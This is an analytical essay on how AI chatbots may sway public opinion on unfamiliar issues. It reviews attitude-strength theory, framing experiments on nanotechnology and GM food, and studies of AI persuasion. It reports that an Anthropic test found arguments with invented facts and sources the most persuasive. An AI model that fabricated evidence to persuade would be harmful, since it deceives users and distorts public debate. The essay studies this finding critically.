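# AI influence on public opinion about new and unfamiliar issues

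## Why AI persuasion is tested on unfamiliar issues, and why the results may matter in themselves

Research on AI persuasion measures how much people's opinions change after they read text from an AI model or talk with one. Researchers usually report a persuasion effect, which is the average difference in opinion between people who received a persuasive message and a control group that did not. Many of these experiments use emerging issues, which are public questions so new or little discussed that most people have no settled opinion on them.

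Rules for AI companions, the chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners, are one such issue. Suppose a woman who has never thought about AI companions asks a general-purpose chatbot whether the government should regulate them. The reply begins with teenagers who become dependent on their companions, goes on to privacy, and mentions near the end that some isolated people find them comforting. She comes away thinking that regulation sounds sensible, though nobody set out to persuade her. A reply that began with the isolated people might have left her with the opposite view. If the chatbot gives the same emphasis to everyone who asks, it has a slant, meaning a consistent lean in what it says on an issue, whether or not anyone intended it.

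Researchers choose unfamiliar issues partly because people's opinions on them are easier to change. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, included a claim about regulating emotional AI companions in a 2024 persuasion test. Its researchers expected views on little-debated topics to be more malleable, and expected arguments to have less effect on polarised topics, where views are entrenched. This is a sound reason if the aim is to compare models, since a test in which nobody changes their mind cannot show which model is more persuasive. Swaying someone's opinion on a topic like the ethics of space exploration also seems harmless. The same researchers ruled out testing AI-written disinformation campaigns on the public as too dangerous, but thought a single argument on a topic with little polarisation was unlikely to change what anyone does.

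Critics usually complain that testing AI persuasion on unfamiliar issues avoids the real problem. Axios' *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024), published in an election year, objected that the test left the effect of chatbots on the most contentious debates unclear. On this view, a result about space exploration is only a stand-in for a result about abortion or immigration. The complaint is somewhat weaker now because researchers also test more ordinary political issues. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six models.

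There is less and less reason to study unfamiliar issues just to predict results on familiar ones, but the results may matter in themselves. Governments will decide whether to write rules for AI companions, for example, and public opinion may influence their decisions. Opinions that seemed harmless to use as a test may therefore affect policy.

### Four claims

That argument needs four things to be true:

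1. Opinions on emerging issues are weak.
2. Weak opinions move more than strong ones when a message stresses some aspects of an issue over others.
3. AI systems reach people early on such issues, before they have heard much from anyone else.
4. The resulting changes of opinion have consequences.

These claims are separate, and each can be true even if the next is false. Weak opinions can be hard to change, for instance because people who don't care about an issue only skim the message. Framing can change weak opinions even if most people first hear about AI companions from their children or a newspaper rather than from a chatbot. And a chatbot can give many people their first view on the subject, which they then forget or never act on.

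Attitude strength is how firmly a person holds an opinion. Weak opinions change more easily, fade sooner and affect behaviour less. *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review, describes strength as what makes attitudes "durable and impactful". Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) reviewed a long dispute over what makes an attitude strong and concluded that strength has several dimensions. A person can therefore be quite certain of an opinion but think it unimportant, and a survey that asks only about certainty would miss the lack of importance.

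Involvement is how much an issue seems to matter to a person's own life, which is separate from whether they already have a view on it. A father whose daughter talks to a companion app every night is highly involved, but may have no idea whether the law should impose an age limit, a warning label or nothing at all. A retired libertarian who would never open such an app has low involvement, but may be certain that the state should not regulate it. Because the father has a reason to look for a view and to read closely whatever answer he gets, we may learn little about him from an experiment that pays uninterested strangers to read about companion apps.

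### What lies behind a survey answer

The idea that many survey opinions are barely opinions goes back to Philip Converse's 1964 paper *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. Converse used interviews that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with 10 in 20 if they had answered by flipping a coin. A person's first answer also predicted their third answer just as well as their second answer did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second answer should have been the better predictor.

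Converse could find only one believable explanation for this pattern, which was that some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. He tested this "black and white" model on a question about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power, and it fit almost perfectly. It fit other questions somewhat less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who had really changed their minds.

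In the model, a share *s* of the public has a fixed opinion and the rest pick a side at random, so the proportion who take the same side twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. This equals 13/20 when *s* = 0.3. By this rough calculation, about seven people in ten would be answering a typical policy question without a fixed opinion. Scholars came to call such answers non-attitudes.

Critics, including the political scientist Christopher Achen, blamed the questions instead, arguing that people have stable attitudes but vague wording makes their reports of them unreliable. Converse had already partly answered this by showing that people who had raised a topic without prompting gave much more stable answers to the same questions. Answers can be unstable even when an issue isn't new, because much of the public may still be unfamiliar with it after politicians and journalists have fought over it for years.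 Converse cites a survey from the time of the televised hearings at the climax of the McCarthy era, in which 30 per cent of the public could not name one member of Congress who was investigating communism.

If Converse was right, the woman who asked about AI companions had no opinion to change. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that most people instead have too many half-formed ideas. They assume that most people hold opposing "considerations", or reasons for favouring one side, on most issues. Which ones come to mind is partly chance, but recently used ones are more likely to come up. In their account, people answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind. Someone who rarely thinks about the issue may recall only one, which then determines the answer.

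One of Zaller and Feldman's interviewees, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending in May because the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher had reasons for both answers, but Converse would have to call the change noise. When interviewers asked people to stop and think before answering, roughly 75 per cent were at least somewhat conflicted on the three issues in the study. People who followed politics least also had less to draw on. They made an average of 2.3 separate remarks on government services, compared with 4.7 among those who followed it most. People's remarks corresponded to the answers they chose, though Zaller and Feldman concede that this alone does not show that the remarks caused the answers.

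The averaging rule explains why people should be easy to persuade on an unfamiliar issue. If each consideration in favour of regulating companions scores +1 and each one against scores −1, a person with two evenly split considerations in mind and a person with twenty both start at an average of zero. If a chatbot then gives both people the same new arguments in favour, the first person's average rises more.

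| Considerations in mind beforehand | Average before | After one new argument | After five new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no basis for an answer | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Two (one on each side) | 0 | +0.33 | +0.71 |
| Twenty (ten on each side) | 0 | +0.05 | +0.20 |

One new argument moves the person with two considerations seven times as far as the person with twenty. In general, adding a consideration of value *v* to *n* others whose average is *m* shifts the average by (*v* − *m*)/(*n* + 1), so the effect shrinks as *n* grows. The example favors the persuader because it assumes that people accept every argument they encounter and weight them all equally.

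The last column matters because chatbots can supply large numbers of arguments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that messages containing more fact-checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, while tailoring messages to the individual added less than one percentage point. This is roughly what we would expect if people average over the reasons they have and the AI gives them more.

### Whether weak opinions really move more

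The chatbot in the companion example not only added arguments but also chose what to put first. A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by which aspects of an issue a message stresses. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, calls this emphasis framing, to distinguish it from equivalency framing, which describes the same facts in different words (5 per cent unemployment or 95 per cent employment). In a small experiment he ran, people read an article that presented a planned Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of either free speech or public safety. When the article was attributed to the *New York Times*, tolerance for the rally averaged 4.22 on a seven-point scale under the free-speech frame and 2.56 under the safety frame. The frame made no difference when the article was attributed to the *National Enquirer*. The effect of a chatbot's framing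 may therefore depend on how credible people find the chatbot.

A chatbot cannot avoid framing altogether. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Psychology of Framing* that every message has to take one form and not another, so even a scrupulously fair answer about companions has to present one point first.

There are decent reasons to expect a larger effect on new issues. Zaller (1992), in *Tests of the one-message model*, argued that familiar and unfamiliar issues produce predictably different patterns of opinion change. In his theory, people reject arguments that clash with their politics only if they know enough to notice the clash. Those who don't "tend to uncritically accept whatever ideas they encounter" (Zaller, quoted by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank). The parties may not have taken sides yet on an emerging issue, which leaves even well-informed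 people without a cue that an argument clashes with their politics.

Another of Druckman's experiments shows how much party labels can weaken a framing effect. Students chose between a safe programme and a gamble to fight a deadly disease. With neutral labels, 68 per cent chose the safe programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved and 24 per cent when they were described as deaths, a gap of 44 points. When the safe programme was labelled with the name of the student's own party, the gap fell to 15 points. The experiment tested equivalency framing, in which the same outcomes are worded differently, and used a made-up scenario, so the exact numbers will not carry over to AI companions. But a public question without party labels looks much like the condition that produced the 44-point gap.

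The evidence on individuals is much less consistent. Druckman reviews several studies in which framing influenced poorly informed people more, and others in which it influenced well-informed people more. The second result may occur because a frame changes how much weight people give to considerations they already have, so it wouldn't affect someone who has none. If so, the woman with no view on companions would be very open to new arguments but less open to a change of emphasis.

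Krosnick and Schuman (1988) report results in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* that are even harder to reconcile with the common-sense view. They ran 27 experiments in American national surveys, varying the wording, form or order of questions, and asked people how strongly they felt, how much the issue mattered to them or how certain they were. None of these measures predicted whom the changes would sway. In an early experiment, a change in question order shifted answers on abortion by about 10 points among people who were very certain of their views and 28 points among people who found the issue difficult, but three repeats and a similar experiment on trade with Japan failed to reproduce the difference.

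I don't think this refutes the argument. Reordering two survey questions is very different from giving someone many reasons in a conversation, and Krosnick and Schuman cite earlier research in which intense and important attitudes did resist persuasive messages. But the survey evidence does mean we can't conclude that framing will change people's opinions on an issue just because the issue is unfamiliar.

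### Being early, and mattering

In the sampling model, reaching people early is a smaller advantage than it seems. A person with only two considerations about an issue moves a long way when a chatbot argues one side, but will move nearly as far back when a neighbour argues the other side the next week. Recently used ideas are also more likely to come to mind, which favours whoever spoke last. An early influence lasts only if no opposing message arrives or if the person starts to judge later messages in the light of the new opinion. Druckman describes two survey experiments by Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault in which the framing effect disappeared when people saw both frames at once. For AI and emerging issues, whether people later hear an opposing view therefore matters more than whether the chatbot reaches them first.

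I think the argument is weakest on consequences, because the people who are easiest to persuade are generally the least likely to act on their new opinions. Converse held that a controversy has political effects only within its "issue public", the minority who have real opinions on it and who write letters and change their votes. On the housing and power question, that minority was under a fifth of the electorate. Zaller made a related concession in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), twenty years after his book on mass opinion. He accepted Gabriel Lenz's finding that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they make political choices. That evidence concerns prominent issues on which party leaders have taken positions, and an opinion picked up from a chatbot on a minor issue might count for even less.

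Weak attitudes can still matter. *Attitude Strength* describes cases in which people with weak attitudes behave more extremely than people with strong ones, because feeling unsure is uncomfortable and acting is a way to restore certainty. Officials may also read a poll on companion apps without knowing how weakly respondents hold their opinions. And people who would never have written a letter about an issue may vote on it in a ballot question, where a view formed last week counts the same as one held for thirty years.

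## Nanotechnology and genetically modified food: opinions on technologies few people knew

AI companions are too new for anyone to know where public opinion on them will settle. Nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, was at the same stage about twenty years ago, and social scientists surveyed people about it then. *Nanotechnology and the Public* (Flagg, 2005) reviewed 20 studies for a network of American science museums. It found that fewer than half of adults in the United States, Canada and Britain had heard of nanotechnology, and only about a fifth could define it at all. In one survey, some people thought "nano" meant grandmother. Companies were already selling tennis rackets and sunscreen that used the technology.

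Genetically modified (GM) food comes from organisms whose genes scientists have altered, for instance to add vitamins or help a crop withstand insects. It was better known than nanotechnology. In a 2005 survey, 66 per cent of Americans said they were at least somewhat familiar with GM food, compared with 42 per cent for nanotechnology, even though interviewers had just read them a definition of the latter. Many people had therefore heard arguments about GM food before any experiment began, while hardly anyone had heard any about nanotechnology. Researchers call this earlier exposure pretreatment.

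### Small shifts in a national survey

In a 2004 telephone survey of 1,536 American adults, the political scientist Michael Cobb gave some respondents extra information that stressed either the benefits or the risks of nanotechnology. He found framing effects that were consistent but not especially large (*Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology*, 2005). Specific risks and benefits affected opinions more than general claims about the merits of science did, and stressing benefits had only somewhat less effect than stressing risks.

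Flagg, who worked from Cobb's manuscript, puts the largest change in attitudes at about 10 per cent. People who heard about health risks became less hopeful and came to see nanotechnology as riskier, but they still didn't think the risks outweighed the benefits. People who heard about health benefits became less angry, though 82 per cent of the public wasn't angry about nanotechnology to begin with.

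Answers about trust in the industry's business leaders changed much more than the others. About half of Americans had little trust in these leaders to protect people from the risks, compared with about three quarters of those who heard about risks unrelated to health. People had opinions about business long before they had any about nanotechnology, and the message may have given them a reason to apply those opinions to the new technology.

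Ten per cent is a modest result for an issue this obscure. If weak opinions change easily, a message about nanotechnology should have had a larger effect. Low involvement may explain this, since few people had much reason to listen closely to a stranger describing it over the phone.

### Frames with and without facts

Druckman, who ran the Klan rally experiment, later tested framing on new technologies with Toby Bolsen. *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions about Emergent Technologies* (Druckman and Bolsen 2009) describes an exit poll on the day of the 2008 presidential election. It was a working paper that became a journal article in 2011. Student teams asked every third voter at polling places in northern Cook County, Illinois, to fill in a questionnaire for five dollars, and 621 did.

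The questionnaire dealt first with carbon nanotubes, tiny graphite structures that can help turn sunlight into electricity, and then with GM food. Polls at the time found that 49 per cent of Americans had heard nothing about nanotubes and 25 per cent nothing about GM food. Every voter read a short description of each technology. A control group then immediately rated their support for it on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "not sure". Their average rating was 4.82 for nanotubes and 4.16 for GM food.

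The other voters read one or two more sentences before answering. In the favourable frame without a fact, they read the claim that most people agree the most important thing about nanotubes is how they will affect the cost and availability of energy. The favourable frame with a fact made the same point through a research finding that nanotubes would double the efficiency of solar cells. The unfavourable frame without a fact emphasised the unknown long-term effects on human health, while the one with a fact described how mice injected with large quantities of nanotubes reacted as they do to asbestos. For GM food, the favourable messages were about hunger in developing countries and the unfavourable ones were about biodiversity.

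Each voter read at most one frame without a fact and at most one fact. For voters who read both, the two supported either the same side or opposite sides. Including the control group, there were nine groups of about 70 people for each technology. The table shows the difference in support between each group and the control group. Where a cell has two numbers, the smaller difference comes first.

| What voters read | Carbon nanotubes | GM food |
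|---|---|---|
| Favourable frame alone; favourable fact alone | +11.0%, +12.1% | +6.8%, +7.4% |
| Favourable frame and favourable fact | +8.5% | +8.9% |
| Unfavourable frame alone; unfavourable fact alone | −15.5%, −18.8% | −11.2%, −13.8% |
| Unfavourable frame and unfavourable fact | −24.1% | −21.2% |
| A frame on one side and a fact on the other | −0.9%, +1.0% (not significant) | −3.6%, −5.3% (not significant) |

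Adding facts to the frames made little difference. The largest gap between a frame with a fact and its counterpart without one was 3.3 percentage points, which is well within chance. When a fact on one side competed with a fact-free frame on the other, their effects cancelled out.

This finding is limited to a comparison of two kinds of evidence, a study and an appeal to consensus. The frames without facts all began with the claim that "most agree", which Druckman and Bolsen included to make them credible. Adding a fact to an unfavourable frame did lower support further. With nanotubes, the combination reduced it by more than a point on the scale, taking the average from mild support to below "not sure". Druckman and Bolsen think this happened because people read two statements instead of one. No group read two statements without facts, so the experiment can't show whether they are right.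 If they are, their result fits better with AISI's finding that messages with more checkable claims persuade more, because people may be persuaded by the number of reasons rather than their factual content.

The table also gives a rough test of whether people change their minds more on a less familiar issue. On nanotubes, 38 per cent of voters chose "not sure", compared with 17 per cent on GM food. Each single message about nanotubes had a larger effect than its counterpart about GM food, as we'd expect if opinions on nanotubes were weaker. But the difference may also reflect the content of the messages, since a comparison with asbestos is more frightening than a point about birds that feed on insects, or the order of the questions, since everyone answered those about nanotubes first.

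### Ten days later

Druckman and Bolsen then emailed the voters, and 206 of them completed a second survey ten days after the election. For each technology they read three new studies, one favourable, one unfavourable and one neutral, and rated how effective each was as information or argument. The favourable study on nanotubes described a material nearly 100 times stronger than steel. The unfavourable one reported that a similar material had been found in British rivers.

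People's early opinions affected how they judged the new studies. By Druckman and Bolsen's estimates, someone who had strongly opposed nanotubes on election day rated the unfavourable study 4.50 out of 7 and the favourable one 3.54. A strong supporter rated them 2.65 and 5.04. Supporters were also more likely to read the neutral study, a forecast of sales, as favourable to nanotubes. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people interpret new evidence to fit what they already think.

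In the sampling model, a later message can undo an early one almost completely. Motivated reasoning would make this harder, because whoever shaped a person's first opinion would also influence how that person judged later arguments. Druckman and Bolsen showed that frames changed first opinions and that those opinions predicted how people judged later studies, but not that the frames themselves changed those later judgments. A voter who distrusts industry might oppose nanotubes on election day and dismiss the favourable study ten days later for the same reason, whatever the questionnaire had said. Controlling for values, trust in science and similar traits left the results almost unchanged, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

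Druckman and Bolsen also told the voters that a second survey was coming, partly to make them form coherent opinions. Someone who idly asks a chatbot about AI companions has no such reason to settle on a view, so the answer may have less effect on how they interpret what they read later.

Biased reading did not push supporters and opponents further apart either. Two people who were one point apart on election day were, on average, 0.37 points apart on nanotubes and 0.64 on GM food ten days later. Druckman and Bolsen suggest that reading a mix of studies moderated people's views. The instability that Converse found could also explain the narrower gap. If many of the first answers were close to guesses, the second answers would have drifted back towards the average even if people had read no studies. The gap shrank more for nanotubes, the less familiar technology, which fits this explanation.

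### Whether the slate was blank

When people have never heard of an issue, it seems that the first message they receive about it could lead them to any opinion. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, in *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested something close to this idea on about 1,850 Americans in December 2006. About 1,500 of them received only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. In this group, 81 per cent had previously heard little or nothing about it, yet 89 per cent gave an opinion on whether its benefits would outweigh its risks, and 53 per cent thought that they would.

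A poll a few months earlier had asked a similar question without the definition, and 47 per cent of people were unsure, compared with 11 per cent in this study. Kahan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the definition. If they are right, two neutral sentences were enough to get about a third of the public to state an opinion.

The best predictor of those opinions was how people said nanotechnology made them feel, on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". Adding feelings to a statistical model raised the share of variation it explained from 18 to 29 per cent, and feelings counted for about twice as much as prior knowledge. Kahan and colleagues conclude that opinions on nanotechnology were "affect driven", meaning they came from gut reactions. But the question about feelings is very similar to the question about risks and benefits. Someone who thinks the benefits outweigh the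 risks will probably also say that nanotechnology makes them feel good, and the survey can't show which came first. It is also unclear where the feelings came from. People who worried about nuclear power and global warming felt slightly worse about nanotechnology, and Kahan and colleagues guess that many people were simply reacting to the word "technology".

The other 350 or so people read two paragraphs before they answered. One described possible benefits, such as better medical treatments and cheaper energy, and the other described possible risks, such as harm from breathing in particles and spying by invisible devices. On a four-point scale where higher scores favour the benefits, they averaged 2.65, almost the same as the 2.66 average for those who read only the definition.

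It did seem to move different groups in opposite directions. Kahan and colleagues had asked about people's values, including whether they put individual freedom (individualists) or the needs of the community (communitarians) first. The researchers expected communitarians to take talk of technological risk seriously and individualists to dismiss it, because it can justify restrictions on business.

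| Group | Average with definition only | Average with both paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |
| White respondents | 2.67 | 2.76 |
| Black respondents | 2.32 | 2.02 |

Before reading the paragraphs, individualists and communitarians held much the same view of nanotechnology. Afterwards they differed in the direction their values would predict, although neither paragraph mentioned politics. So people had no settled opinion about nanotechnology, but their values helped them decide which paragraph to believe. This weakens the argument that people can't resist a message on an emerging issue because the parties haven't taken sides. Their values may give them some of the guidance that party labels provide on other issues.

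The evidence for this is weak, though. The gaps are small, and the group that read the paragraphs had only about 350 people before it was divided into subgroups. Kahan and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a significant result in the predicted direction. Even so, the change in the gap between Republicans and Democrats was not statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.11. They interpreted this as an 89 per cent chance that the effect was real, which is a common misreading of p-values.

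If the pattern is real, a perfectly balanced chatbot could leave average opinion on AI companions unchanged and still divide its users. A test that reported only the average persuasion effect would miss this.

People who already knew a lot about nanotechnology liked it more than those who knew little, averaging 3.33 compared with 2.51. Reading the two paragraphs did not seem to improve the opinions of people who knew little, who averaged 2.50 afterwards. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan argued that people keen on technology hear about new inventions first, and that earlier polls "have been confusing cause with effect".

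Cobb found in 2010 that familiarity also changes how people respond to a message. He surveyed 849 people about using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. NC State, his university, reported that balanced information about risks and benefits raised support among people who knew something about the subject, while mentioning the risks slightly lowered support among those who had never heard of nanotechnology. Some participants also saw a picture of a tiny medical device. The picture had no significant effect overall but alarmed people who were new to the subject, according to the university's press release *Survey* (2010).

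### A chatbot answers questions about GM food

All of these experiments used short, one-way messages. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead had 813 people in China discuss GM food with a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model. GM food is not a new issue in China. Rumours that modified crops are a tool of American economic dominance have spread for years, and food-safety scandals have made people wary. But the science is too technical for most people to check.

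Participants first rated GM food on a seven-point scale. They then told the chatbot about their main concern, asked it between one and five more questions, and rated GM food again. The conditions differed only in the information the chatbot had about the participant. It had none in the first condition. In the others, it had the person's demographic details, their view of the risks of GM food, or both. According to Xi and colleagues' summary, the general instruction cast the model as an expert on GM food and did not mention persuasion.

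Average attitudes rose from 3.77 to 4.62, and willingness to buy, eat and share GM food rose from 3.59 to 4.61. By comparison, the favourable messages about GM food in Cook County raised support by about 0.4 points at most. But everyone in the Chinese study used the chatbot, including the group that Xi and colleagues call the control, so nobody answered the questions twice without discussing GM food with it in between. Kahan and colleagues avoided asking the same question before and after reading because people may change their answer to seem open-minded. The 0.85-point rise in attitudes is therefore not a persuasion effect as defined earlier, and the chatbot's real effect could be much smaller.

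The experiment does test personalisation fairly. A chatbot given both a person's demographic details and their view of the risks raised attitudes by 0.19 points more than one given neither. Providing only one of the two made no reliable difference. The 0.19-point gain is itself uncertain, because it was the only one of three comparisons to reach significance, with a p-value of 0.03. AISI also found that personalisation adds little.

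The extra gain appeared among the 257 people who were already fairly relaxed about the risks, but not among the 556 sceptics. How far the sceptics moved overall is less clear, because Xi and colleagues write in their results that simply chatting had the maximum possible effect on sceptics, but in their conclusion describe the change among highly sceptical people as limited.

People with more experience of AI changed their attitudes less. Xi and colleagues suggest this is because regular users have seen more of its mistakes. If so, a chatbot's influence on new issues may shrink as people get used to it, though regular users may also differ in other ways that could explain the result. The sample was unusual, since 94 per cent had some college education and 87 per cent lived in cities. Xi and colleagues could trace 88 per cent of the chatbot's factual claims to credible sources. They measured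 attitudes again straight after the conversation, so the study does not show how long the change lasted.

### What became of opinion on nanotechnology

Researchers in the 2000s expected nanotechnology to become controversial. Kahan and colleagues thought it could divide the public as nuclear power had. Don Braman, one of those colleagues, said in a release from the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which helped to fund the study, that polarisation was not inevitable but was likely unless government, business and educators did more. The project's director, David Rejeski, said in a Pew Charitable Trusts release that how people heard about nanotechnology could "make or break this technology".

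Nanotechnology never set off a public fight on anything like the scale of the one over nuclear power. A blog post on Big Think explained the early calm by noting that nanotechnology had stayed on the science and business pages. The post argued that most people trust scientists and regulators with a new technology unless something suggests that it conflicts with other values, such as those of religion or environmentalism.

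There is little sign that the first frames people heard settled their opinions. The experiments showed that a sentence or two could change an answer given moments later, but none showed that the change lasted. In a study of irradiated food that Druckman and Bolsen cite, the effect of information had largely disappeared after three months. Outside the experiments, many Americans probably never heard one argument about nanotechnology, let alone enough for the first to affect how they heard the next. This case therefore doesn't really test whether early frames last. GM food did attract public criticism, and the Cook County voters liked it less than nanotubes (an average of 3.94 compared with 4.63). But a single poll can't show whether the criticism lowered their opinion of GM food or whether they were already uneasy about it.

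Local officials wrote the first American rules on nanotechnology, when most of the public had barely heard of it. In December 2006, Berkeley, California, began to require companies to report how they would handle nanoparticles safely. The city's hazardous waste director had never heard of nanotechnology until the University of California proposed to build a research laboratory. The director sent a list of questions that began with "What the heck is a nanoparticle?"

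## Anthropic's 28 emerging issues, and tests that sort topics by strength of opinion

The voters in Cook County changed their answers more on carbon nanotubes than on GM food. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar issues in this way can show whether opinions on unfamiliar ones are easier to influence, but researchers studying AI persuasion have seldom done it. Anthropic's 2024 test used only unfamiliar issues, several later studies used mostly familiar ones, and the studies that cover both were usually designed to answer a different question.

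### A test made up entirely of emerging issues

In April 2024, Anthropic published a test of whether newer and larger models write more persuasive arguments. It compared five of its own models, from Claude Instant 1.2 to Claude 3 Opus, its most capable at the time. The researchers prepared 56 claims, one on each side of 28 topics. The topics included online content moderation, ethical rules for space exploration and acceptable uses of AI-generated content.

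Three people wrote an argument of about 250 words for each claim, and the most persuasive author earned a bonus. The models wrote arguments of the same length under four instructions. The first asked for a case that would convince a sceptic, the second for the style of an expert persuader, and the third for logical reasoning. The fourth allowed the model to invent facts and sources.

The study had 3,832 participants. For each argument, three participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read the argument in favour of it, and rated their support again. The researchers averaged the three changes to get the argument's score. One participant who moves up by three points raises that score by a whole point, so we can learn very little from a single argument's score, and the findings depend on averages over many arguments.

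The human-written arguments changed ratings most on average, but the difference from Claude 3 Opus's arguments was not statistically significant. Among both small and large models, each new generation was more persuasive than the last. The instruction that allowed invented facts produced the most persuasive arguments overall, and logical reasoning worked better than emotional language. Most readers either kept their original rating or raised it by one point.

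As a control, some people read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their ratings hardly changed, which Anthropic took as a sign that the control had worked. But this control can't rule out that people changed their ratings on other issues out of politeness. A reader who wants to seem open-minded can easily go from 4 to 5 on the ethics of space exploration, but would look foolish changing their rating on when water freezes. Anthropic acknowledges that some participants may have exaggerated how much an argument changed their minds. Like the Chinese study of GM food, the test had no control group on its own issues, so its results aren't persuasion effects.

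Some of the claims concerned unsettled questions of AI policy. Claude 3 Opus argued that "emotional AI companions should be regulated" because they could lead to unhealthy dependence, social withdrawal and poor mental health. One of the human writers supported the same claim by arguing that companions artificially stimulate hormones involved in attachment. Readers found the two arguments equally persuasive. Anthropic, which sells AI models, had therefore measured how well its models could change people's minds about rules for AI products. Its report on the study discusses elections and disinformation at some length, but presents the companion claim only as an example of the method.

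### Why the test can't show that emerging issues move more

Anthropic chose emerging issues because it expected opinions on them to be more malleable, but it described this as a hypothesis and the study did not test it. Testing it would require giving similar people similar arguments about, say, space exploration and abortion, and comparing how much their opinions changed. The study included only emerging issues, so it has no average change on established issues to compare with.

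Results from other studies are a poor substitute. Chen and colleagues compared AI models with campaign advertisements on two issues that Americans have argued about for years. Conversations with the models raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for immigrants in the country illegally by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Conversations arguing against a $15 minimum wage raised opposition by about 14 points, compared with an estimated 6 for a video.

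These effects suggest that AI can change many people's minds on well-known, partisan issues, but we can't tell from them whether it would change more minds on an obscure one. Chen and colleagues used models more than a year newer than Claude 3 Opus. Their participants had a conversation, while Anthropic's read a single argument. They also counted how many people took a side, while Anthropic averaged responses on a seven-point scale. Any of these differences could affect the results more than the choice of issue.

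Anthropic's control provides one comparison between firm and loose beliefs. People who were sure about the freezing point of water didn't change their views, while people with looser views on emerging issues did. But the freezing point is a fact, so any argument against it has to be a bad one. A firm opinion about abortion might be easier to change with a good argument.

The 28 topics probably also differed in how familiar they were. Politicians had been fighting over content moderation for years by 2024, while few people had ever been asked about ethics in space. Anthropic released its data, so anyone could check whether opinions moved more on some topics than on others. But the readers rated only their support for a claim, so a researcher would have to guess how familiar each topic was or run a new survey.

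### Debates on topics of low, medium and high opinion strength

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), sorted the topics in their experiment by strength of opinion. They started with 60 debate propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Sixty Americans rated how much they agreed with each one, how much they knew about it and how debatable it was. The researchers dropped the 10 propositions on which people were most united and the 20 least debatable. They divided the remaining 30 into three equal tiers by how far people's agreement was from neutral.

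Another 900 people then took part in 600 online debates, each lasting about ten minutes. Each participant was randomly assigned a topic, a side to argue and an opponent, which was either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received personal details such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

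GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had the personal details. The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2 per cent higher than in ordinary debates between two people, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 26.0 to 160.7 per cent. This odds ratio of 1.812 means that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time when the two weren't equally persuasive (1.812 / 2.812). Without the personal details, it had no reliable advantage.

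Salvi and colleagues then analysed each tier separately. GPT-4 with personal details had a strong and statistically significant advantage on topics of low and medium opinion strength. On topics of high opinion strength, the advantage was 64.2 per cent and not significant (p = 0.14).

The experiment gives no good evidence that strong opinions reduced GPT-4's advantage. An advantage of 64.2 per cent is still large, and its confidence interval runs from −14.7 to +216.1 per cent, so it is compatible with GPT-4 doing slightly worse than a human or tripling the odds. Each tier contained only a third of the debates, and analysing the tiers separately doesn't test whether they differ from one another. In the preregistered analysis, which had no condition for human opponents with personal details, GPT-4's advantage was significant in all three tiers.

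The tiers are also a rough measure of attitude strength. Distance from neutral shows how extreme an opinion is, which is different from how firmly someone holds it. A teacher who has argued about school uniforms for twenty years may be neutral because she sees good points on both sides, while someone who first heard of an issue this morning may "strongly agree" and change their mind later the same day. Since the researchers wanted topics that people could debate, even the low tier consisted of fairly well-known questions. They also asked participants how much they had thought about their topic before, which is closer to familiarity, but their main results compare the tiers and not those answers.

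The results are also harder to interpret because participants had to argue a randomly assigned side. In every condition except the one with a personalised GPT-4, their opinions tended to move towards that side. Spending ten minutes finding reasons for a position may have persuaded people of it, whatever the opponent wrote. Someone who asks a chatbot a question about AI companions doesn't have to argue for a position.

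The biggest problem with using the study to test whether weak opinions are easier to change is that it measured GPT-4's advantage over human opponents. Suppose everyone moved by one point on the low-strength topics, whoever their opponent was, and nobody moved on the high-strength ones. GPT-4's advantage would be zero in both tiers, even though only the weak opinions had changed. To find out which opinions are easier to change, researchers need to compare people who had a persuasive conversation with people who had none, separately for each kind of topic.

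### What averages over many topics leave out

The same problem affects *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which combined seven early studies comparing AI with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants in total and gave 12 estimates of the difference in persuasiveness, two of them from the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a negligible difference that could easily be due to chance.

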